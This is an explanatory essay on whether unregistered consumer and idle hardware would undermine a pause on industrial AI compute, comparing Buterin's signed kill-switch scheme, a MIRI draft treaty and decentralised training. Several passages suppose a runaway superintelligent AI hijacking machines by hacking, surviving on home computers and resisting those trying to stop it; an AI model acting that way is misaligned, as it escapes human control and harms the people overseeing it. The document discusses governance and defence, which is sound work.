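# Whether Consumer and Idle Hardware Would Undermine a Pause on Industrial AI Compute

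## What a pause on industrial compute covers and what it leaves out

A compute pause is a proposed policy under which governments would temporarily stop or sharply reduce the use of large collections of AI chips. "Compute" means computing power. The best-known version that exempts personal machines comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he called for a standing ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years by controlling industrial-scale AI hardware but not consumer hardware. Critics argue that AI development could continue on gaming graphics cards, old cryptocurrency rigs and idle servers pooled over the internet.

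### Why governments look to chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, plus people who know how to combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy, whereas a chip is a physical object in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) built the standard case for regulating AI through hardware on this difference. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, and whoever controls them can keep others from using them. A handful of companies dominate the key steps of chipmaking, and a single company dominates some of those steps.

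The physical scale of the largest training runs makes them hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts their power demand well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. Splitting a run across several sites does little to conceal who is doing it. Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news outlet Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), even counting capacity at separate locations.

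Kryś and colleagues therefore distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates a run across its own data centres, from decentralised training, in which many separate owners contribute machines over the ordinary internet. A register of industrial hardware works well for distributed training, so the dispute is about decentralised training.

The case for regulating chips has always been about large quantities of them. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, mainly to protect privacy. They concede that as hardware and software improve, people will be able to reach more AI capabilities, some of them risky, on compute that nobody governs.

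### Cap, threshold and total

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They measure the speed of a chip in operations per second (FLOP/s). A slow machine can therefore reach any FLOP total if it runs for long enough.

Analysts usually add up the speed of different kinds of hardware in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter in training, so a total in H100-equivalents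 tends to overstate what a collection of consumer machines can do.

With these units, a pause can limit three different quantities.

A **training cap** limits the total FLOP used in one training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and on-site inspectors for runs above 10^22. Their cap is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was not the largest of its time and which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

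A **cluster threshold** sets the size above which a group of chips must be kept in a monitored facility. The draft treaty puts it at 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own. The threshold is meant to make the cap enforceable, since inspectors cannot watch every computation but can try to ensure that any cluster they are not watching is too slow to matter. At full nominal speed, 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations. At 30% of nominal speed, the rate that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes for a large data centre, they need nearly seven years. At that same rate, a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, about the largest in Epoch AI's count, needs about three hours.

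A **limit on total compute** covers all the compute running at once, regardless of its purpose or owner. Buterin's proposed 90 to 99% reduction is one example.

Proposals for a pause treat consumer hardware differently. A cap on training compute applies wherever a run takes place, so ten thousand gaming PCs that together exceed 10^24 FLOP would break it just as a data centre would. Scher and colleagues also set a cluster threshold, and they count chips as one cluster if they share a building, if fast links join them, or if their owners have networked them to work on a job together. A volunteer pool with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents would therefore already be illegal under their treaty. But such a pool would be hard to detect because it has no large building to photograph and no unusual electricity bill, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers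 at all (they add that it would be wrong to try). Buterin's scheme deliberately leaves consumer hardware out. It puts the off-switch inside industrial chips, so a person who trains a model on a home machine during the pause breaks no rule.

### Which work needs the chips to be together

Model development has stages, and they differ in how badly they suffer when the machines are far apart.

*Pretraining* is the first and traditionally the largest part of training. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a vast body of text or other data. *Post-training* is any later adjustment of those parameters, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. *Inference* is running a finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer questions or do work.

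In ordinary pretraining, each chip processes its share of a batch of data, and then all the chips must exchange and combine their corrections before the next batch can begin. According to Transformer, this happens several times a second, which is why data centres connect chips with short, very fast cables. Researchers have found ways to make these exchanges much less frequent, with some loss of quality.

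Reinforcement learning depends less on fast connections between machines, because much of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do alone. According to Epoch AI, developers often let machines generate attempts with a copy of the model that is two to five updates out of date, so a slow connection delays less of the work. Inference needs the least communication if the whole model fits in one machine's memory, because that machine can answer a question by itself. If the model does not fit, the owner has to split it across machines, which must then exchange data for every fragment of text.

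Scattered hardware therefore performs worst in pretraining, the stage that most compute rules were designed to limit. The draft treaty partly accounts for this by treating any further training of a model that already existed when the treaty began as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general cap. The lower cap matters because anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and skip the expensive pretraining stage. Sastry and colleagues regarded published parameters as a significant threat to any regime that relies on compute being scarce.

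One person can run one copy of a suitable model at home, but running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips. These typically sit in central clusters and, as Kryś and colleagues point out, cost more than most people or groups can pay. Proposals for a pause differ on whether they would restrict inference. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues targets training and lets existing models keep running in monitored facilities. They warn that if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, governments would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) would have an international agency oversee both the training and the running of AI from the start. Buterin's switch would stop industrial chips whatever they were being used for.

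### The hardware outside the register

Which hardware a pause misses depends partly on how officials keep the registry. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres. A registry that tracks individual data-centre chips from the factory would include even a pair of servers in an office basement, which a registry that starts at a cluster threshold would miss. The table assumes a registry of industrial AI hardware with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

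| Hardware | Usual owners | Can it train a neural network? | Would an industrial register list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs (graphics processors) | Individuals, internet cafés, small studios | Yes, though with much less memory than a data-centre chip | No |
| Laptops and desktop AI machines | Individuals, offices, universities | Yes, but slowly; better suited to running models or adjusting small ones | No |
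| Former Ethereum mining GPUs | Former miners and people who bought their cards second-hand | Yes; they are ordinary graphics cards, many of them old | No, once scattered; yes, if enough of them still stand in one hall |
| Bitcoin mining machines | Mostly mining companies | No | No, and it would not need to |
| Idle servers | Companies, universities, cloud providers | Yes if they contain GPUs; hopelessly slow for large models if they do not | Yes in a registered data centre, busy or not; no in a small machine room |
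| Small clusters of data-centre chips | Start-ups, university laboratories, small rental firms | Yes, and better than anything else in this table | Only above the threshold, unless officials track each chip |

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network rewarded people for a memory-heavy calculation that ordinary graphics cards did well, so miners bought those cards in large numbers. Ethereum then abandoned mining, but the cards are general-purpose processors, and their owners can use them for neural networks by installing different software.

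A Bitcoin machine cannot train a neural network. Its chips calculate one function, SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of digits that looks random. The machine applies the function to slightly different inputs, trillions of times a second, in search of an output below a target value. The designers built that calculation into the circuits and left out everything else to save power. Training a neural network means multiplying large tables of numbers, keeping billions of parameters in memory and changing them step by step. A Bitcoin chip has no circuits for those multiplications, hardly any memory, and no means of loading another program, so its speed in hashes per second cannot be converted into FLOP/s. Epoch AI's estimate of how far decentralised training could grow cites Bitcoin as evidence that scattered owners can together pay for some $30 billion of equipment. A mining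 company could reuse its buildings and power supply for AI, but it would have to buy AI chips, and the register would list those.

Small clusters of data-center chips deserve more attention than the focus on gaming PCs suggests. Under the draft treaty, two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the threshold and stay unmonitored, while three in one building count as a covered cluster. Two such servers are far better suited to training than consumer graphics cards with the same total nominal speed, because they have fast links within each machine and 80 gigabytes of memory on every chip. If these clusters turn out to be the main source of leakage, a lower threshold or a register of individual chips would deal with much of it without affecting home computers.

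### How much leakage is too much

Leakage is AI work that continues during a pause on hardware the pause does not cover. Some leakage is certain to occur. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think the controls could succeed because the most powerful models are the most likely source of serious danger. Scher and colleagues are more concerned, and argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. By that standard, 1% of the world's compute could be far too much to leave unmonitored.

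Buterin's target is a 90 to 99% cut in the world's available compute. If hardware outside the register made up more than a tenth of that compute, switching off every industrial chip would still fall short of 90%.

A pool of hardware undermines a training cap if it can finish a forbidden run before the pause ends. Whether it can depends on its effective throughput, which is the speed of a central cluster that would do the same useful work. This is the pool's nominal speed minus the losses from waiting, slow links, small memories and absent machines. To perform 10^24 operations in a year, a pool needs an effective throughput of about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the nominal speed of 32 H100s. Matching the largest runs known at the end of 2025 would take far more. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet-based pretraining runs used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest centralised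 ones, which implies a target of around 6 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach that, a pool would need the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s working without loss for a year, or half as many for two years.

A pool could therefore easily exceed the treaty's cap and still be hundreds of times too slow to reproduce a frontier model. Checking whether consumer and idle hardware would undermine a pause requires two numbers. The first is how much effective compute the unregistered machines that people can actually gather would deliver over one or two years, and the second is how much would defeat the purpose of that particular pause.

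## The case for registering only industrial hardware

Buterin proposed his pause in answer to critics of an earlier essay, which introduced d/acc (decentralised, defensive acceleration). The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. He said very little there about how to slow dangerous AI. People in the AI safety community replied that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, too soon for the defences to be ready. In his later essay, *d/acc*, he called this the most compelling argument against the earlier one, and asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and strong AI might be only five years off.

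His first choice was liability. Victims could sue whoever caused the damage, starting with the users of an AI system, since they decide what to do with it. He would turn to a hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Even then, he wanted governments to build the ability to pause but hold it in reserve.

Two of Buterin's worries about regulation shaped the design. The first was that rules go out of date. SB-1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its v3 model, which Buterin considered state of the art, for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to inference. His second worry was the military. He thinks armed forces are the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster, and governments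 usually exempt them from safety rules. He wanted a control that would still work after AI methods changed and that nobody could easily waive for a favoured user.

### How the switch would work

In the basic version, owners register their AI hardware and officials verify where it is. Others had already proposed both measures. Neither turns any hardware off, but together they let a government identify which owners to order to shut down, and they help inspectors check that those owners obeyed.

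Buterin's more advanced version builds the shutdown into the hardware. Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip in new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer hardware. The chip would let the machine run only if it received a valid digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. (A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.) If any of the three stopped signing, every machine with the chip would stop within about a week.

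One body could therefore start a pause, but all three would have to agree to end it. This makes the switch easy to use in an emergency, but a single incompetent or captured body could also shut down most of the world's AI industry, a risk Buterin does not discuss.

The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies could not authorise one operator's hardware without authorising everyone's. Optionally, the trusted chip could also require proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Presumably this would stop them from passing signatures privately to an army or a favoured company. Buterin argues that a pause imposed only by law would be much more likely to end up with exemptions for such groups.

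The 90 to 99% in his proposal is the share of the world's compute that would have to carry the switch, and the remaining 1 to 10% would be whatever lacked it. The three bodies could not choose to leave a tenth of the switch-equipped machines running, because all those machines would stop together.

That remainder would include consumer machines and hardware in countries that refused to take part. It would also include every industrial chip made before the scheme began, because Buterin describes fitting the trusted chip to hardware as it is produced. Governments would have to control the older chips through registration and inspection, or wait for new ones to outnumber them. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, every new chip had the switch and the old chips all kept running, the switch would cover 90% of compute after three to four years and 99% after nearly seven. A government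 that waited for an emergency to start the scheme would have to rely on the register alone.

### His reasons for leaving consumer machines alone

Buterin's main reason for registering only industrial hardware is that a target of 90 to 99% can be met without the last few per cent. Going after them would mean putting what he calls "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and forcing harsh measures on small countries. He already accepts that some AI work will continue during the pause.

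The exemption also follows from Buterin's politics. Elsewhere in the same post, he mentions a hypothetical world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He rejects that kind of safety because the central authority is often the source of the danger. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him about d/acc, listed trust in authority among the interview's topics and described it as a major and overlooked cause of disagreement about AI. Someone who trusts governments may see a switch in every laptop as expensive and unpopular, but Buterin sees it as a new threat that a somewhat more complete pause would not justify.

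He also expects the weekly signature to protect the exemption, because a machine with the switch has to go online once a week. He thinks this is annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. This is one of his weaker arguments, since most laptops go online every day anyway and their owners would hardly notice one more automatic check. Owners might well object to a machine that a foreign body could turn off, and their opposition could protect the exemption, but it would have little to do with the inconvenience.

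Industrial chips can end up in homes. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, worried that chip rules would reach his home workstation, pointed out that old server hardware eventually becomes cheap enough for people like him to run. A second-hand data-centre chip would still have its switch, so Buterin's scheme would reach some homes within a few years even if no government extended it to consumer hardware.

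His last reason is that even an incomplete cut would matter. He says that AI quality has depended heavily on available compute across several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach. Cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could therefore decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI won a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it.

In that scenario, the dangerous AI already exists and needs hardware to run on. Taking away most of its hardware would weaken it at once, even if some copies survived on home machines. A pause meant to stop anyone from building such an AI is harder to defend this way, because a developer with less compute can still finish later. A one-month training run would take ten months at a tenth of the speed, which fits inside a one-year pause. At a hundredth of the speed, it would take more than eight years. The difference between a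 90% cut and a 99% cut could therefore decide whether a pause prevents new training, but Buterin treats the whole range as good enough.

His liability proposals would also cover some consumer machines. If an AI took over equipment, for example by hacking, and used it in a catastrophic act, the equipment's owner or operator could be liable. Read literally, that includes a person with a badly secured gaming PC. The rule would give people a reason to keep a runaway AI off their machines, but it would not give anyone the power to switch those machines off. It also would not address owners who deliberately lent their machines to a training project.

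### What counts as industrial

Buterin never defines "industrial-scale" hardware, which could mean either a type of chip or a size of installation. If it means a type of chip, every data-centre chip needs a switch, even a single one under a desk, and gaming cards never do. If it means a size of installation, ten thousand gaming cards in one hall need switches, but the data-centre chip under the desk doesn't.

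The trusted chip fits the first reading better, because the manufacturer installs it before anyone knows where the hardware will go. A register can follow the second, since officials can record how much hardware is at each site. Only the register and its inspectors could stop someone who filled a warehouse with gaming cards, because those cards would have no switch. Buterin's proposal would therefore still need its simple part, the register, after the cryptographic part was in place.

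Buterin returned to the distinction in December 2025, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. He replied on X that policymakers and engineers should prepare a "pause button" for a moment of acute risk instead of slowing AI down immediately (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). As before, the button would cut computing power by 90 to 99%. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he supported separating the largest clusters from consumer-grade AI hardware and wanted AI development to be decentralised.

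The two policies would work at different times. A moratorium on construction slows growth in the stock of AI chips but leaves existing data centres running, so it would be little help if a dangerous system appeared next month. Buterin's button would have no effect until it was used in such an emergency, when it would stop most of the chips. It would also depend on continued chip production, because the switch would spread only as new hardware replaced or outnumbered the old.

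As both outlets summarise his reply, Buterin does not specify how to treat hardware that falls between very large clusters and consumer devices. This includes small clusters of data-centre chips, which a register based on size would miss. Reading "industrial" as a type of chip would cover them, and seems better for someone who wants both a strong pause and a consumer exemption.

### Cheating and enforcement

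A commenter told Buterin that it was naive to expect a pause of this size without military enforcement, which the commenter said was clearly not going to happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He claimed only that his version was less difficult than other pauses, because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that later wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips, which takes months of preparation, whereas under an ordinary agreement it could secretly turn its machines back on.

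This addresses the fear of sudden cheating well. A company legally ordered to power down a data centre can restart it overnight, and other countries might not find out for some time. But manufacturing AI chips takes specialised factories that few countries have, so other countries would probably get some warning.

But a delay of months is shorter than a pause of one to two years. A country with its own chip factories could start preparing on the first day and be running new hardware well before the pause ends. A country without factories could use hardware that never had a switch, including old industrial chips and gaming cards bought in bulk before the pause. In his reply, Buterin assumes that cheaters need new chips, but the consumer exemption leaves them a legal stock of existing ones. How much this weakens the pause depends on how many such cards anyone could gather and how well they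 would work together. Buterin also assumes that nobody can disable the trusted chip. He suggests random inspections, which would help in countries that admit inspectors.

Buterin has less to say about persuading governments to join. He discusses the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin considers this risky and would rather have equal limits for everyone, reached by "actually trying to cooperate". This preference does not explain why a country that expected to win the race would sign. The commenter's objection stands on this point, and Buterin more or less concedes it when he calls the task daunting.

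His case against slowing technology in general raises a similar problem. He writes in *d/acc* that standing still is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most and finds deniable ways to keep advancing will get ahead. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a restraint that has succeeded so far, but adds that such strategies cannot work forever. The soft pause is consistent with this argument only because it is short and the switch makes cheating slow, so his objection would apply to a permanent pause.

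### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of the company Extropic, takes the point about cheaters much further. Under the name Beff Jezos, he became a leading voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc), which favours developing technology as fast as possible. He debated Buterin on a podcast from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The crypto arm released the episode on 25 March 2026 as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and a16z reissued it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

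About eight minutes of the programme deal with whether to slow AI down. The producers sum up Verdon's position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward", and Buterin's as accelerating carefully or risking a loss of control. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand account of the dispute, reports Verdon's e/acc argument that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous actors pull ahead, and that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Buterin also wants to prevent a monopoly on AI, but he does not trust a race to do it. Neither the producers' summary nor the second-hand account says whether either man thinks home GPUs would undermine a pause.

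Verdon's objection still applies to the consumer exemption. If a pause stopped the large companies but exempted gaming PCs, the less scrupulous actor could be a group that legally pooled those PCs.

One criticism of Buterin in the second-hand account also helps his case here. The criticism is that blockchain projects cannot distribute control over AI, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few organisations can afford them. That is a reasonable objection to governing AI with blockchains. But if so few organisations own the necessary hardware, a switch in their machines would stop most frontier training, and the unscrupulous group with its gaming PCs would start from very far behind. The e/acc case against a pause is therefore stronger when the rival is a government with its own data centres than when it is a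 pool of volunteers.

### Five years from supercomputer to laptop

Buterin says that liability and the hardware pause both have gaps and can only be temporary. As a rule of thumb, he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

He gives no calculation for the five-year figure, and faster chips alone could not account for it. The largest sites have about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and no current laptop matches even one H100. To close that gap in five years, laptops would have to become more than twelve times faster every year. The rule is plausible only if better algorithms and smaller models close most of the gap, and even then it is more plausible for running a capable model than for training one from scratch.

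Even taken at face value, the rule supports exempting laptops from a short pause. Suppose a two-year pause began in 2027. During the pause, laptops would go from matching the supercomputers of 2022 to matching those of 2024. They wouldn't match the supercomputers of 2027 until 2032, three years after the pause had ended. If the pause lasted more than five years, laptops would catch up while it was still in force, and governments would have to regulate them or abandon the pause.

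The five years could be shorter. Buterin's rule is about one laptop, and a few thousand machines would reach the same point sooner if their owners could connect them well enough. Without large clusters, researchers would also have a stronger reason to make AI cheaper to train. The DeepSeek model that Buterin cites against SB-1047 is also a problem for his argument here, because if developers can train a state-of-the-art model for a few million dollars, they could do more with the compute left over during a pause. But a pause would also slow research on algorithms that depends on large clusters, which could make the five years longer.

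Buterin wants to spend the time on defences against an AI taking over by hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague, or manipulating people. He thinks one year of "wartime mode" could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work. (His English text says the value of the extra time "should not be overstated", but this is evidently a slip, as the translation *Vitalik's new article* (2025) has "underestimated".) The comparison with a century is rhetoric, and he does not estimate how long any particular defence would take to build. Some of the work would need AI, which he recommends as a tool for building other technologies, and during the pause the defenders would have only the same leftover hardware as everyone else.

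## The case that unregistered hardware would erode a pause

Buterin accepts that some AI work would continue during a pause, but he bets that the leftover hardware is too weak to matter within a year or two. Others think this hardware could do much more, but they disagree about how to respond. Some are building the networks that would use it. Others want governments to monitor those networks or set stricter limits, and a few see continued AI work on this hardware as a reason not to pause at all.

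### The companies that want it to work

The most confident claims come from start-ups that train AI models on other people's machines. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six of the most prominent had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. One of the six, Pluralis Research, has its case set out in *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), which argues that loosely connected "swarms" of consumer machines can train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

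Slow home internet connections are the obvious objection. Long puts the gap at 100 to 1,000 times, although the speeds he quotes (200 megabits per second over the internet and 500 gigabits in a data centre) differ by 2,500 times. He replies that engineers designed today's training methods for data centres, and that methods designed for slow connections lose far less speed. Researchers had already trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit links at about half the usual speed. That model was small even for 2024, when Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

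Long also denies that large models need large machines. A consumer card cannot hold a whole 70-billion-parameter model, but one layer takes only about 2 gigabytes, so each machine could hold part of the model. He concedes that small machines may use more energy for the same work, but points to savings such as cooling, which typically accounts for about 40% of a data centre's operating costs. He then argues that price hardly matters, because people will use the best model available, and he expects that model to come from whoever gathers the most compute.

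His case therefore depends on the size of the swarm, and his own figures for volunteer computing weaken it. The largest volunteer effort he cites, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in March 2020. The H100s that Meta alone planned to buy by the end of 2024 would have had nearly 300 times that speed. So Long relies on paid networks instead. Bitcoin mining drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what those H100s would use, and he takes this as evidence that a single protocol can gather far more compute than any company.

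Bitcoin shows that people will buy and run a vast amount of equipment if someone pays them. But Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, and a training network would need its own source of money. Most Bitcoin machines ended up with mining companies. If a paid AI network grew the same way, its hardware would sit in large halls, and an industrial register would list it.

Long wants an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the big AI companies. He does not discuss a pause, and he leaves the effects on AI safety to later essays. But if a pause switched off the industrial clusters, a swarm might be the only place to train a large new model, and people who wanted one would have much more reason to join a project like his or pay for it.

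### Nobody to send the order to

Kryś and colleagues track the same technical work but do not share Long's enthusiasm for it. They expect it to spread AI capabilities to more people, particularly through post-training, which can be done over slow connections. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' parameters stopped, because a decentralised network could then produce open models of its own.

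They also worry that a government that wanted to inspect or stop work on a fully peer-to-peer network would have nobody to send the order to. The machines coordinate directly with one another, newcomers join without anyone's approval, and if one machine drops out, the others reorganise and carry on. The same problem could apply to running a finished model. According to Kryś and colleagues, people in decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution to it.

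In Buterin's best scenario, a pause deprives a runaway AI of 90 to 99% of its hardware. The scenario depends on the remaining machines being weak, and they are weak partly because they cannot easily work together. A mature peer-to-peer network would give such an AI a ready-made way to combine them.

No training network had got that far when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025. In most designs, one server combined the results or one organisation told the machines what to do, and a government could order either to stop. Start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, but these scored worse than models of similar size trained in the ordinary way. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how much of that gap will last.

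They take no side on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. It could weaken a few companies' control over AI, and it could let the owners of private data contribute to training without handing that data over. If decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene.

They also expect the big companies to keep their lead, since those companies can copy any method that works and will still have far more chips. This is reassuring in normal times, but during a pause those chips would be off, so a network would have a fixed target, the frontier on the pause's first day. Whether it could reach that target depends on how many GPUs it could gather, a question Kryś and colleagues leave to future work.

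### Why the treaty drafters set their limits so low

Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Setting the cap too low would deprive the world of some useful models, but setting it too high could be fatal. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they want some margin in case the algorithms improve.

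Scher and colleagues propose the lowest cap among comparable proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight schemes for international control, four of which give figures. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre each set the limit at 10^27. Miotti would start regulating clusters at about 100 H100-equivalents and Aguirre at about 1,000, compared with 16 for Scher and colleagues.

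The 16-chip threshold follows from the cap, because a cluster of that size would take years to reach it. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week of heavy use even to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. The drafters think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they accept that the threshold may have to drop to eight chips.

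Proposed caps also limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to prevent someone from combining several small ones. Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that small unregistered clusters of data-centre chips, not gaming cards, could together exceed these caps at extra cost.

The *Summary* of the treaty by MIRI, the drafters' institute, says the thresholds are meant to exclude "most household and personal use". It rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, a ratio that fits gaming cards better than ordinary laptops. At that ratio, roughly 50 to 160 gaming PCs would reach the threshold. No household has that many, but a large internet café might. The treaty counts machines in one building as a cluster, so it would need an exception for such places.

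They do not expect home computers to stay harmless. Researchers have historically cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the threshold would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same margin of safety. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to fewer than two after two years, and after about four years a single gaming PC would exceed it.

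Scher and colleagues write that "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They reject monitoring those computers, so they would instead ban the research that would make them dangerous. Their treaty might have to last for decades, so the risk matters more to them than to Buterin, whose pause would end before a single home computer became dangerous.

### Eight H100s

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would allow even less. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In its online supplement, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs" (under the heading *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*).

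The proposed limit is only an example, because its proponents do not claim to know where the danger begins. They argue for a low limit because they believe everyone will die if it is set too high. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so they expect a limit that is too low to hamper only a few people with interesting projects. But the same reasoning would also support a limit of four chips, or one. It gives no reason to stop lowering the limit until it affects so many ordinary owners that the harm is no longer small.

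Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose going that far. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the supplement, they expect governments to be able to control AI facilities "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". They think governments can find every relevant data centre as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. But if algorithms keep improving, smaller numbers of chips will become dangerous, and eventually governments may be unable to stop superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that governments should act soon.

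A fixed limit would therefore go out of date. At a threefold improvement each year, halving the threshold from 16 H100s to eight would offset less than eight months of progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, extends it.

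But the limit could not fall for long before it reached gaming PCs, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want a research ban. They fear that even if governments banned new language models, people could study existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and design algorithms that need far less hardware.

A limit on new H100s would not affect the GPUs that people already own. Under a forum copy of Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter suspected that there were enough old GPUs to fill training centres even if the supply of new chips stopped. The commenter asked whether anyone could cripple the ones in consumer machines and crypto farms.

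### Leakage as a reason not to pause

Opponents of any pause tend to worry about leakage to other countries. In the discussion of her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose calls a global pause highly unlikely and asks whether a stop-gap pause that never became global would be worse than no pause. Verdon similarly warns about less scrupulous actors.

The AI researcher François Chollet, in a remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog, calls compute caps pointless, compares them to limits on the size of databases and predicts that they will not age well. He thinks the technology itself needs no regulation, so his objection would hold even if no compute escaped the cap.

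An opponent could extend either argument to home hardware and say that a pause would let a network nobody can inspect take the lead, leaving the world less safe than before.

To undermine a pause, a network of gaming PCs would have to be fast enough to build something dangerous before the pause ended. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but that company has data centres. If the network were too slow, the policy would be flawed but would still have stopped the largest training runs.

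### The argument in four premises

Long and the treaty drafters would agree on very little, but their claims fit together into one argument against exempting consumer hardware:

1. Enough capable hardware exists outside the register, and its owners would make it available. Counts of gaming cards, former mining rigs and idle servers test this, together with the turnout that volunteer and paid networks have achieved.
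2. Those owners can connect their machines over the internet to train a single model. The best evidence is the largest runs that anyone has completed this way, especially any that used consumer cards. Epoch AI's forecast of how far such runs could grow is also relevant.
3. After all losses, the pool could build something within one or two years that the pause was meant to prevent. Measurements of bandwidth and memory limits test this, and so does the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs.
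4. Someone would organise the pool, and governments would be unable or unwilling to stop it. The record of the start-ups bears on the first half, and the rules that people would accept for their own machines bear on the second.

If all four are true, the exemption defeats the pause. The argument is much stronger against a strict cap than against a ban on new frontier models. By MIRI's ratio, a pool of about 100 to 320 gaming cards could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, but matching the largest runs of 2025 would take about 60,000 to 190,000 cards. Both estimates assume perfect efficiency, which no pool of home machines will come near.

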